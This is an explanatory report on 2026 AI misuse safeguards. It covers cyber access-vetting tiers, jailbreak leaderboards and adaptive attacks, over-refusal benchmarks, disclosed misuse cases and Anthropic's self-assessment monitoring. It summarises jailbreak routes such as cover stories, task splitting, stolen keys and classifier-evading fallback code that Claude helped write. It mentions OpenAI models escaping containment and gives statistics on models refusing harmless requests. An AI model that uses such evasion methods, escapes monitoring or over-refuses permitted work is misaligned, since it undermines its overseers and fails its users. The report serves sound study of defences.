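Anthropic has run its Cyber Verification Program since April 2026. At first it had a single level of access to Opus and Sonnet models. In October, Anthropic split it into three tiers and added Mythos. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms as of early December:

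| Tier | Work it unlocks | Who can apply | Users | Target wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack code | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Authorised tests of critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None set |

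Individuals must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must also give their legal name, address and registration number. For the Red Team tier, they must run background checks and provide evidence of their work. For example, a small testing firm without an industry accreditation must have been registered for at least a year, have two testers with recognised certificates, and provide a recent report or client reference. Anthropic reviews every Specialized application together with the US government.

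Every tier prohibits some activities, including extortion, mass destruction of data and attacks that knock services offline. Anthropic warns members that its safeguards may also block some work their tier allows. InternetUA reported in July that verified professionals had found both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models inconsistent, answering a request in full one day and refusing the same request the next.

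### OpenAI's changes of August 2026

OpenAI's equivalent was called Trusted Access for Cyber in May, when the company published *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). On 10 August, less than a month after the Hugging Face disclosure, OpenAI announced two tiers under the name Daybreak. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explains that Daybreak Blue removes the separate cyber safeguards from GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's general model at the time. Daybreak Red gives access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less.

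OpenAI measured how often each version completed requests for advanced attack work, such as combining several flaws into one exploit:

| Version | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the classifiers made almost no difference here, because the model itself still refused. A vetting programme that only changes the classifiers' threshold therefore cannot give professionals help with this kind of work. The test provides little evidence about ordinary defence, though, since Blue is meant for tasks such as code review and incident response. A developer might also hesitate to allow some of the requests. One of OpenAI's examples is a request for a tool to access protected browser data on a Mac, which a professional tester might need but a thief would also want.

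OpenAI also tightened its internal safeguards in the same month. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) describes stronger isolation for experiments, a two-week pause in some training, and new monitoring that used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. These measures were meant to stop OpenAI's own models from escaping again, and they did not change what customers could ask.

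In September, OpenAI limited the advanced cyber abilities of its next model, Astra, to a small group of testers at first, with Daybreak Blue to follow. It had concluded that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human guidance. Fortune (2026) reported that the group included the US government and some companies in the trusted access programme, but OpenAI declined to name the companies. Vetting gives trusted users more access, and OpenAI applied the same idea to restrict accounts it considers higher-risk, which got a model that refuses a broader range of requests.

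Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI expected the safeguards to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend" at launch, but it gave no figure for how much harmless work they would block.

### Stolen accounts and dishonest insiders

Both companies try to make verified accounts hard to steal. According to The Tech Outlook's *OpenAI introduces Advanced Account Security, a new opt-in setting for ChatGPT accounts*, OpenAI began requiring stronger sign-in for individual members in June, and software passkeys were enough at first. From September it required physical security keys. Anthropic makes Defense members replace their API keys, the codes that let software use the model, at least every seven days, so a stolen key works for seven days at most. From 15 December it will stop accepting API keys from these members.

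The tiers also limit the damage from account theft. Somebody who steals a Defense account gets no help with writing attack code, and the access works only inside the approved organisation. Anthropic (2026) warned in an approval letter, which a member posted in September, that the access would not carry over to the same person's other workspaces.

A dishonest employee is harder to stop, because they pass every sign-in check. Background checks and limits on the number of users help, but Anthropic has to detect any remaining abuse in the traffic. It keeps members' data for this purpose, has people review automated warnings and can withdraw access at any time. Authorised break-in tests are hard to tell from real break-ins, so reviewers may need to know which systems the member has permission to attack. Anthropic requires in-house red teams to confirm that somebody with authority over the systems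 approves each test in advance.

Monitoring also has a gap, because organisations that Anthropic has already exempted from its data retention rule can use the programme on the same terms. These organisations are probably large and well known, but a dishonest employee at one of them would face less scrutiny than a freelance researcher does.

### Waiting times and exclusions

Reported waits for approval vary widely. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whom Claude blocked one morning in May and Anthropic approved that afternoon. In October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* still listed a target of seven business days for a reply. By December, the Defense target had fallen to two days, but Red Team reviews were taking longer than their two-week target because of high demand. Members who use Mythos through a cloud provider wait about five business days longer.

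Even two days is too long in an emergency such as the intrusion at Hugging Face, which lasted about four days. Both programmes already existed when Diana Kelley, security chief at Noma Security, complained in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* that no frontier developer offered incident responders a verified way around the safeguards. Her claim was not quite right, but the programmes were of little use to anyone who had not joined beforehand. Lee argues that "an exception process is not a fallback" and so advises testing an open-weight model in advance.

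Other defenders can join only at the lowest level, or not at all. Individuals are limited to the Defense tier, so an independent researcher who writes exploits to prove flaws are real may still be blocked. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, and about countries where a government could force a member to hand over its access. These precautions against misuse are sensible, but they also exclude honest defenders because of where they work.

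Some people could join a vetting program but don't want to. The engineer who wrote as techtipsy objected to handing over his passport and letting Anthropic keep his data just to secure his own product. A company's stored data may include details of unpatched flaws in its software, which would be valuable to a thief.

Vetted companies can use their access to help others. Anthropic lets approved firms use Claude on a client's systems as long as the client never prompts the model directly. OpenAI allows several large companies to build its cyber models into their security products, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) lists Cisco, Bianco's employer, among them. A hospital can then get help without applying for access, though it has to buy that help from an approved company.

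## Independent comparisons: are models that refuse more harder to jailbreak?

Developers published or commissioned most of the test results described so far. Outside groups have also compared models from different companies, and their results suggest that a model's refusal rate is a poor predictor of how well it resists jailbreaks. Two models can refuse the same harmful requests equally often, even though easy, well-known tricks jailbreak only one of them.

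These tests are hard to compare because testers choose their own harmful requests, attacks and definitions of success. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, published in June 2026 by the research institute GovAI, notes that there is no agreed way to judge biological safeguards or compare them across models.

### What a reliable jailbreak costs

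In July 2026 the non-profit FAR.AI published *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which puts a price on jailbreaking each model. The team combined 67 common jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums, into 1,500 attacks. They assembled 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer designed the other 500. The attacks had to extract answers to 360 harmful requests, divided equally among five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

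A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one domain. To save money, the researchers first tried each attack on eight requests per domain, then tried those that passed on 24 more, and ran only the attacks that passed both screens on all 72.

| Model | Harmful requests answered without a jailbreak (of 360) | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks |
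|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 18 | 231 |
| Grok 4.5 | 15 | 63 | 385 |

For the first column, the researchers sent each request ten times and counted it as answered if the model complied at least once. By this measure, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro look equally safe when people ask plainly, but nearly half of the expert's attacks worked reliably on Gemini and none did on Sol.

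FAR.AI's headline prices are simple averages. It divided the cost of attacking a model by the number of universal jailbreaks found at random, which gave $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. Timm and colleagues also estimate what a careful attacker would spend to find just one. This attacker tests each candidate on 8 requests, drops it if fewer than half succeed, and tests the survivors on 103 requests in all, enough to tell a success rate of 75% from one of 85% fairly reliably. The expected cost is

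cost = c × (8 + 95s) × (N ÷ W) × R,

where c is the price of one request, s the share of candidates that survive the first test, N the number of candidates, and W the number expected to pass both tests. R raises the price when the successful jailbreaks are near-copies of each other, since ten versions of one trick are harder to stumble on than ten different tricks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a request costs 5 cents, one candidate in ten survives the first test, one in 100 passes both, and there are no near-copies (R = 1). The attacker sends 17.5 requests per candidate and tries 100 candidates, at a cost of about $88.

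By this method, a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 on Grok and $307 to $581 on Gemini. These ranges exclude biology, where the calculation yielded no universal jailbreak for either model. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says that both models broke for under $300, but this is true only of the simple average.

For Fable 5 and Sol, W is zero, so the formula gives an infinite price. The researchers instead set W to 3, because finding no successes rules out an expected number above 3 with 95% confidence. This gives a minimum price of about $14,200 for each model. The minimum depends on the size of the test, and would have doubled if they had tried twice as many attacks without success, so it cannot show which model is stronger.

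### What the leaderboard can and cannot show

Timm and colleagues also recorded how often each service blocked a plain harmful request before the model wrote anything. Fable 5's service blocked every request in every domain. Gemini's blocked nearly all the biology requests and almost nothing else. Grok's blocked about 80% of the biology requests, 39% of the chemical ones and few others. The random attacks produced no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models, so this kind of blocking probably helps.

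Defences other than blocking requests can also work. Sol's service blocked few plain requests about chemical, nuclear or explosive threats, yet the model also resisted jailbreaks in those domains, presumably because of its own refusals or later checks on its answers.

FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in the week of 13 July, after Anthropic had tightened the cyber classifier and before it relaxed the biology one, so the result applies to Fable 5 with a very wide safety margin. FAR.AI sent no harmless requests. A model that refused everything would therefore have ranked first, and the test cannot show how much of Fable 5's margin was needed.

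The automated judge, which used GPT-5.4 mini, also made mistakes. Compared with human reviewers on 600 answers, it wrongly reported a jailbreak in 2.3% of the failed attempts and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. If it missed that share of every attack's successes, an attack that worked 95% of the time would score about 73% and would not count as universal. The totals for Grok and Gemini are therefore probably too low, and a total of zero doesn't rule out an attack that works on most requests. However, the reviewers found no real jailbreak among 200 sampled attempts on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

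Neither the judge nor the reviewers checked whether the answers were accurate, so the test doesn't measure uplift. The researchers also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, because running them at this scale would cost too much. FAR.AI also tests safeguards for developers, and the report's acknowledgements don't name a funder.

### Attackers who adapt

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* draws on attacks from public contests, in which people can change their approach after each failure. Gray Swan runs every new model through its own private tests and publishes the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Its results for three models released in November 2026 were:

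| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 24 attempts for a 50% chance of at least one successful biological jailbreak against Astra, and about 11 against Gemini 4 Neon. A low success rate per attempt is therefore only moderately reassuring when attempts cost nothing.

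In Gray Swan's November contest, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, 2.8% of which succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open-weight model from Nvidia. About three-quarters of the participants never succeeded.

Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers cannot train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking them. The company pays the contest prizes and tests models for developers such as Anthropic. Like FAR.AI's prices, its rates for chemical and biological attacks are based only on successful attacks, so a model does not score better for answering harmless questions.

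Other tests with longer conversations found weaknesses in every model tested. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cisco's researchers got biological weapons information from major chatbots within five turns, with success rates of up to 88%. In *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute described breaking every system the institute had tested. Breaking the biological safeguards took about five hours, and breaking those on other harmful content took about ten minutes.

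Davies also found that scores on capability tests explained only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097), so developers cannot expect models to become secure just by becoming smarter. The time some models resisted jailbreaks rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months, which Davies attributes to engineering effort.

### Harmless questions that sound dangerous

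None of these tests measures how many harmless requests a model refuses. Researchers have studied that separately since at least 2023, when XSTest appeared. It contains harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer process, and similar questions that are unsafe. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page lists 450 questions and marks the test as saturated, meaning models now score too well for it to distinguish them.

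*OR-Bench* extended the idea to about 80,000 questions. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's page on the benchmark, it includes sensitive but harmless questions that models should answer and toxic ones that they should refuse. *OR-Bench* compared 32 models and found a strong correlation between refusing toxic questions and refusing harmless ones. This does not prove that the trade-off is unavoidable, because the correlation could also arise if some developers build few safeguards of any kind and their models therefore refuse almost nothing.

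The most detailed recent evidence concerns biology. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models from ten developers on 542 questions written by 15 specialists. Of the questions, 398 ask for hazardous information, including dual-use research that the specialists would allow verified scientists to see. The other 144 are harmless, though many were deliberately written to be close to hazardous. The researchers asked each question ten times and had three small models vote on whether the answer gave the requested information. They counted blocks by a classifier the same as refusals by the model.

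SecureBio ran the study with money from two philanthropic funders and several AI companies, which had no say in the questions or the analysis. SecureBio has since repeated the test regularly, and the newest figures below come from its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026).

| Model | Hazardous questions refused | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 76.3% |
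| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5% | 78.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.6% | about 98–100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, May | 45.5% | about 98–100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, July | 73.5% | almost unchanged |
| Grok 4.7, early October | 88.5% | about 97–99% |
| Grok 4.7, early November | about 80% | about 97–99% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 29 October | about 99% | 37.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 5 November | about 99% | 56.7% |

Refusal rates for hazardous and harmless questions rise together only among the strictest models. Models that refuse up to about 80% of hazardous questions can still answer nearly every harmless one. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes another such model, which refused 63% to 67% of hazardous questions, depending on the category, and answered 97.2% of harmless ones. In the original study, only Claude models refused more than 90% of hazardous questions, and they also refused a substantial share of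 harmless ones.

Gemini's change is the best evidence against a fixed trade-off. Between May and July, its refusal rate for hazardous questions rose by 28 points, while its refusal rate for harmless ones barely changed. SecureBio found that all the refusals in May came from the model itself, but nearly all those in July were blocks by the service, so Google had probably added or tightened a classifier.

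Opus 5.5, by contrast, improved by refusing fewer harmless questions. In one week it began answering about 28 more of the 144 harmless questions while refusing almost as many hazardous ones as before. Anthropic had released it with safeguards similar to those of Fable 5.1, so these figures are also the closest available to an outside measurement of how the company's recent safety margins affect biology questions. In the bell-curve model, the change increased the distance between the two groups of scores from about 2.0 to 2.5 standard deviations, compared with roughly 3 for Grok 4.7. By BioTIER's labels, Anthropic's system was stricter than Grok's but worse at separating hazardous questions from harmless ones.

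That comparison is somewhat unfair to Anthropic, which blocks much professional biology on purpose and may draw the line elsewhere. Marshall and colleagues also tested only plain questions, not jailbreaks, so their results don't show whether a wide margin still works when someone disguises a request, which is the argument for having one. They did find that a high refusal rate can leave large gaps. The four models with the highest refusal rates, all Claude models, still answered up to 83% of the questions on one hazardous topic, which the researchers did not name. Blocking more questions on neighbouring topics would not narrow that gap.

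A refusal rate averaged over ordinary traffic can hide almost all of these refusals of harmless questions. On 5 November, Opus 5.5 still refused 43% of BioTIER's harmless questions. If questions like these made up 0.5% of a service's traffic and the model refused nothing else, its overall refusal rate would be only about 0.2%.

### The same models in both tests

FAR.AI and SecureBio both tested three of the same models around the beginning of July. The refusal rates for harmless requests in this table are from May, but they had hardly changed by July.

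| Model | Hazardous biology questions refused | Harmless biology questions answered | Universal jailbreaks found, all domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.0% | roughly 86–89% | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.5% | about 98–100% | 249 |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.3% | about 98–100% | 0 |

GPT-5.5 refused the fewest hazardous questions and almost no harmless ones, but none of the 1,500 attacks worked reliably on it. Gemini refused more hazardous questions and was much easier to jailbreak. A model can therefore resist common attacks without refusing many harmless questions.

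Three models are too few to establish a correlation, and the two tests cover different subjects. Gemini withstood the random attacks in biology, and they produced universal jailbreaks only in the other four domains. OpenAI may also have meant GPT-5.5 to answer some of the dual-use questions that BioTIER counts as hazardous, in which case its low refusal rate reflects policy rather than a security failure. A better test would send the same models harmful requests, both plain and disguised, and similar harmless requests on the same day.

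### Combining refusals and answers in one score

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index on 1 December that comes closer to this comparison. It combines five evaluations, including versions of OR-Bench and FORTRESS and a new test of whether refusals hold up under common jailbreak techniques. The original FORTRESS, whose leaderboard Scale Labs publishes, pairs every adversarial prompt with a harmless counterpart, so a model that refuses everything scores poorly on the harmless half.

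The index averages the two rates but gives more weight to refusing harmful requests, and the choice of weight can decide the ranking. In the November BioTIER results, Opus 5.5 refused 99% of harmful requests and answered 56.7% of harmless ones, while Grok 4.7 refused 80% and answered about 98%. If refusals count twice as much as answers, Grok scores higher, 86 to 85. If they count three times as much, Opus scores higher, 88 to 85. Testing cannot determine the right weight, because it depends on how much worse a missed attack is than a mistaken block, as in the break-even rule.

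Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their developers' own services, with all their safeguards, but runs open-weight models without any classifiers. This is a fair test of what an attacker can do with a downloaded model, but it understates the safety of a company's product that runs the same model with classifiers.

The index also deliberately starts with harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. This makes it easier to agree on how a model should respond, but it leaves out most of the dual-use work that a wide safety margin blocks. A model could score very well and still be nearly useless to a virologist or a penetration tester. Nvidia and Microsoft, which both make AI models, helped develop the risk classification that accompanies the index.

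### Why defences look better in papers

Many researchers report defences that stop more attacks without refusing more harmless requests. Two examples from 2026 are Zhang and colleagues' detector and Anthropic's exchange classifier. Marshall and colleagues cite FalseReject, a 2025 project that trained models to reason about sensitive but harmless prompts and reduced over-refusal without making the models less safe.

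Such gains can be real, but Nasr and colleagues found that they often shrink when attackers adapt. Researchers usually test a new defence against existing attacks, and may have trained it on similar ones.

A defence's low rate of refusing harmless requests may not last either. Researchers usually report false positives at the threshold that stopped existing attacks, but catching attacks adapted to the defence may require a lower threshold, which would block more harmless requests. They may also measure false positives on unusually easy prompts, as Tehabsim and colleagues found with Zhang's detector.

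Tests of commercial models show the same difference between fixed and adaptive attacks. *aiXamine* (2026) scores models from 0 to 100 on two sets of fixed attacks and on PAIR, an adaptive attack in which a second language model rewrites the request after each failure. Gemini 3 scored about 95 and 96 on the fixed attacks but 20 on PAIR. Grok 4.1 scored 99 and 97, then 38. GPT-5 fell less, to 75, and Claude 4.5 hardly fell, scoring 96. Because the overall score averages the three results, Gemini 3 still gets 70 overall.

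Qwen3.5-27B, a small open-weight Chinese model, did even better than Claude in this test, with 99 on PAIR. Yet a much larger model from the same family, Qwen3.5 397B, refused fewer than half of BioTIER's hazardous questions when asked directly, so the rest needed no jailbreak. The two models may differ, but the contrast also shows how much a ranking depends on which requests the testers consider harmful.

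### Why one refusal proves little

A single refusal shows only that the system declined one wording of one request on one occasion. A model's output is partly random, so the same prompt may get a different answer next time. That is why BioTIER and FAR.AI's test of plain requests both repeat each question ten times. Even ten refusals are weak evidence of how the system would respond to other wordings, as Kapoor and colleagues found with small open models.

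According to *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, secretly asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for help with violence and attacks on infrastructure. All four refused at first, so a test that stopped at the first reply would have given them all a perfect score. The investigators kept trying, and in under 12 hours on each service they got information that the office judged usable for planning an attack.

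The result also depends on which safeguards are switched on. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers tests of several versions of the model on requests for help evading DNA order screening. The versions with full safeguards always refused, but an early version without the biological classifiers rarely did. The classifiers had masked a weakness in the model's own training, so an attacker who got past them would have met little further resistance. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request even without the classifiers.

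Finally, developers change safeguards after release without changing the model's name. GPT-5.5 refused 67.2% of BioTIER's hazardous questions in May and 52.3% in July. The May figure was out of date within weeks, and a jailbreak test run before such a change may be out of date too.

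## Misuse in practice: what blocking, monitoring and substitution do

Jailbreak tests measure how hard it is to get a harmful answer out of a model. They can't show whether attackers do less damage when a developer blocks more requests, because an attacker may also steal someone else's account, hide the purpose of the work or switch to another model. The best evidence comes from misuse that developers have found on their own services and chosen to disclose.

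### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking campaign by a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group used Claude Code to do most of the work of attacking roughly thirty organisations. The hackers told the model they worked for a security company and were testing defences, and they split the attack into tasks that each looked harmless on their own.

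That counts as a jailbreak, because the group talked the model out of refusing. But the group probably had no cyber classifier to get past, since even Opus 4.6, a later model, had no safeguards that blocked hacking requests. Even a classifier with a narrow margin would have been an obstacle. Under the rules for Fable 5, the cover story would not have helped with writing attack code, which the classifier is meant to block even for an authorised test. The group might still have got help with tasks that look like ordinary programming or data analysis.

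### The cases of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes misuse of Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. It reports only one case of misuse involving a Fable or Mythos model, which was illicit distillation (secretly training another model on Claude's answers). Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that in many of the cyberattacks, people mainly supervised while the AI did the work.

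Anthropic does not say whether broader blocking would have helped, so the last column of this table is inferred from Anthropic's rules for the Fable models.

| Case | Model | How the culprits got help | Would a wider margin have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia-linked espionage against more than 20 organisations | Haiku, Sonnet or Opus | No jailbreak described | Partly, but much of the work looked like ordinary programming |
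| Data theft by suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters gang | Haiku, Sonnet or Opus | Partly through stolen API keys | Partly, for the same reason |
| Search for unknown software flaws by a group in Changsha, China | Haiku, Sonnet or Opus | No jailbreak described | Probably most of the search |
| Attacks on European political groups by one hacktivist | Haiku, Sonnet or Opus | Stolen API keys | Probably the attack code, but not the sorting of stolen data |
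| Spyware aimed at people in Iran | Not named | Splitting the work into harmless-looking pieces | Partly |
| Bird flu research from an unsupported country | Sonnet 4, then Haiku 4.5 | Using models with weaker safeguards | Only if Anthropic had widened it on those models |
| Grant application for poxvirus research | Opus 5 | The classifier allowed it | Yes, along with much legitimate research |
| Dating apps that passed off AI personas as people | Not named | Instructions that looked like ordinary role-play | No |

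Hardly any of these cases needed the kind of jailbreak that testers look for. In the Iranian case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic found its safeguards less consistent when the user spread the work over smaller sessions. The dating apps used more than 4,700 AI personas to talk to at least 25,000 people, and no single conversation revealed the fraud. These requests looked ordinary, so a classifier could have caught them only by blocking a lot of ordinary work too.

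The Changsha group is the best argument for a wider margin. The group, which included at least two undergraduates, set up AI agents to examine the compiled software of security products around the clock, and one workflow found more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in a month. Fable 5.1 blocks searches for flaws in compiled software, so the same rule on the models the group used would have interfered with the central part of its work. It would also have blocked every honest researcher who examines such software.

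Bans deter these attackers less than assumed in the earlier calculation. The hacktivist used stolen API keys for a month, so a ban would have affected the keys' owners first. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fake accounts that it says the Chinese company Alibaba was using for distillation, Alibaba quickly moved to a second pool. Having to get more accounts is a serious obstacle for an amateur, but not for an organisation that can buy or steal thousands of them.

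The break-in at Hugging Face did not involve a jailbreak either. OpenAI had itself reduced its models' safeguards, so a wider margin on its public products would have made no difference. According to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have also reported distillation attacks. Distillation can use enormous numbers of harmless questions, so blocking more questions about dangerous subjects does little to prevent it.

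### No before-and-after count

No developer appears to have published a count of real misuse before and after it widened a safety margin. Attempts at misuse are a good reason to have safeguards, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* argues, but they don't show how much a wider margin adds to security.

The lack of Fable cases in Anthropic's report is only weak evidence that Fable 5's safety margin worked. The model was available for about two of the nine months covered, and four of the five biology cases date from May, before its launch. Anthropic describes five main cyber cases and five biology cases, or slightly more than one a month. If Fable 5 would normally have attracted a quarter of such cases while it was available, the expected number would be about 0.6, with a 55% chance of seeing none even if the margin had stopped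 nobody. Anthropic published only its most notable cases. Finding no Fable cases among the rest would be stronger evidence, but Anthropic gives no total for them.

Counts of banned accounts are also hard to interpret, because they rise when detection improves as well as when misuse increases, and fall if attackers learn to hide. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), an article by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that about two-thirds of the banned accounts had used AI to make malware and other attack tools. All these bans came before Fable 5, so they could serve as a baseline for later counts.

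The months when Anthropic's biology classifiers did not cover its contractors can't provide a count of harmful exchanges either, because Constantin reports that logging was also off. Contractors are not typical users in any case.

A useful count would give the number of cases per million conversations in which a model gave an attacker real help. Anthropic would have to use the same detection method before and after the change. It would also have to publish figures for each of its models, because a fall on Fable and an equal rise on Opus would mean that attackers had switched models rather than stopped.

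### Where blocked attackers go

Some blocked users do move to other models. In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research was on making a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer it. The platform's developer had built a fallback that sent requests to a competitor's model if Claude would refuse them.

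Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The developer then changed the platform to send biology prompts to more permissive models, and the virus research continued. The developer also wrote a test that failed if a forbidden prompt reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code for this work, because the developer described it as a way to reduce over-refusal.

The classifier did stop Claude from answering the requests it was designed to block, which is all a developer can achieve by blocking. But the move to other models also left Anthropic with less information. Anthropic discovered the platform because the classifier had blocked a request, and it can't investigate requests that go straight to a competitor.

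The bird flu case is more encouraging. A researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about adapting the virus to mammals. All of them went to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, because the classifiers on stronger models blocked such work. Anthropic estimates that these models provided mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design, much less than a stronger model could have given. However, Anthropic discovered the case in May, so the classifiers involved predate the very broad one on Fable 5.

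The result is different when the substitute is better. A customer of another covert reseller used Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application for poxvirus research in about an hour. The project aimed to weaken the virus, though the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one, and the classifier let it through. Fable 5 would probably have blocked these requests, since it still diverted virology after August, but it would have diverted them to Opus 5, the same model that drafted the application.

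### What a substitute does to the value of a margin

The break-even rule can take substitutes into account. If D is the damage from a successful attack, g the attacker's chance of success with the guarded model's help and s the chance with the best available substitute, then the cost of a missed attack is

M = D × (g − s).

In an invented example where D is $100,000, g is 60% and s is 10%, M is $50,000. Moving from setting A to setting B, which blocks 2,250 more harmless requests for each extra attack stopped, is then worthwhile if a mistaken block costs less than about $22. If a better substitute appears and s rises to 50%, M falls to $10,000 and the break-even cost of a mistaken block falls to about $4.40. The guarded model is as dangerous as before, but stopping an attack on it prevents much less harm because attackers can do more with the substitute.

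A safety margin is therefore most useful when the guarded model can do something no substitute can. At Fable 5's launch, this was true of writing attacks, where the underlying model was far ahead of Opus 4.8, but hardly true of reproducing known flaws.

Such gaps can close quickly. Opus 5, released within three months, made up more than half of the difference in Anthropic's Firefox test. It has similar safeguards against writing attacks, so it is not an easy substitute, but its result shows how soon a less capable line of models can catch up. Bianco believes open-weight models have already closed most of the gap in reasoning, though that is a broad judgement rather than a measurement of hacking skill. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may give defenders an advantage before attackers can easily get the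 same abilities.

Distillation could shorten that period. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba's campaign, and says Alibaba used them to improve its Qwen models. In Anthropic's research, distillation from a frontier model helped another model gain dangerous abilities even when the exchanges contained little about biology or hacking, and Claude's safeguards did not carry over. The security argument against distillation is sound, though Anthropic also has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying its models. Fable 5 also has a classifier against distillation. If it works, it preserves the lead that makes the cyber and biology margins worth having.

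Most of the attackers in Anthropic's report did not need the strongest model's lead over weaker ones. They used familiar methods, such as stolen passwords and phishing, and models below the frontier did the work of a team quickly and cheaply. Widening the safety margin on the strongest model does nothing about this misuse as long as cheaper models will do the same work.

### Claude's assessment of its own conversations

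A developer can also answer a suspicious request and investigate afterwards. In October Anthropic published a method for this called self-assessment, which it had used since June. After each answer, the system adds a short hidden instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*). Claude reports whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and gives a one-sentence reason.

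This takes little computing because the system still has the results of processing the conversation in memory, whereas a separate classifier would have to read everything again. It adds less than 2% to the computing required, according to a Chinese account by AI寒武纪 (2026), *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户*.

Anthropic trained Claude for this in two stages. Claude first learned from example assessments by Mythos Preview, then practised on simulated conversations, where it was rewarded for agreeing with that model's judgement. The researchers also left all examples of hacking or financial fraud out of the training data as a test. AI寒武纪 reports that Claude still detected these kinds of misuse almost as well, which matters because a developer can't list every kind of misuse in advance.

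On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. These rates measure agreement with another AI system rather than the share of all real misuse caught, so a disguised attack that both systems miss doesn't lower them.

Self-assessment has found misuse that other methods missed. AI寒武纪 describes one API customer found this way who was responsible for more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse. Anthropic reported the case to the US clearing house for such cases. In September, self-assessment also led Anthropic to a gang that was using Claude Code to automate romance and investment scams. Neither case concerned hacking or biology, the main subjects of Fable's safety margin.

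### Why a mistaken flag is cheaper than a mistaken block

A false positive rate of 1% would be very high for blocking. In the invented example of a million requests, now treated as conversations, self-assessment would flag 78 of the 100 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. Blocking the harmless ones would interrupt about 10,000 people, while flagging them for review would interrupt nobody. If a reviewer spent a minute on each flagged conversation, review would take about two hours for every harmful conversation found.

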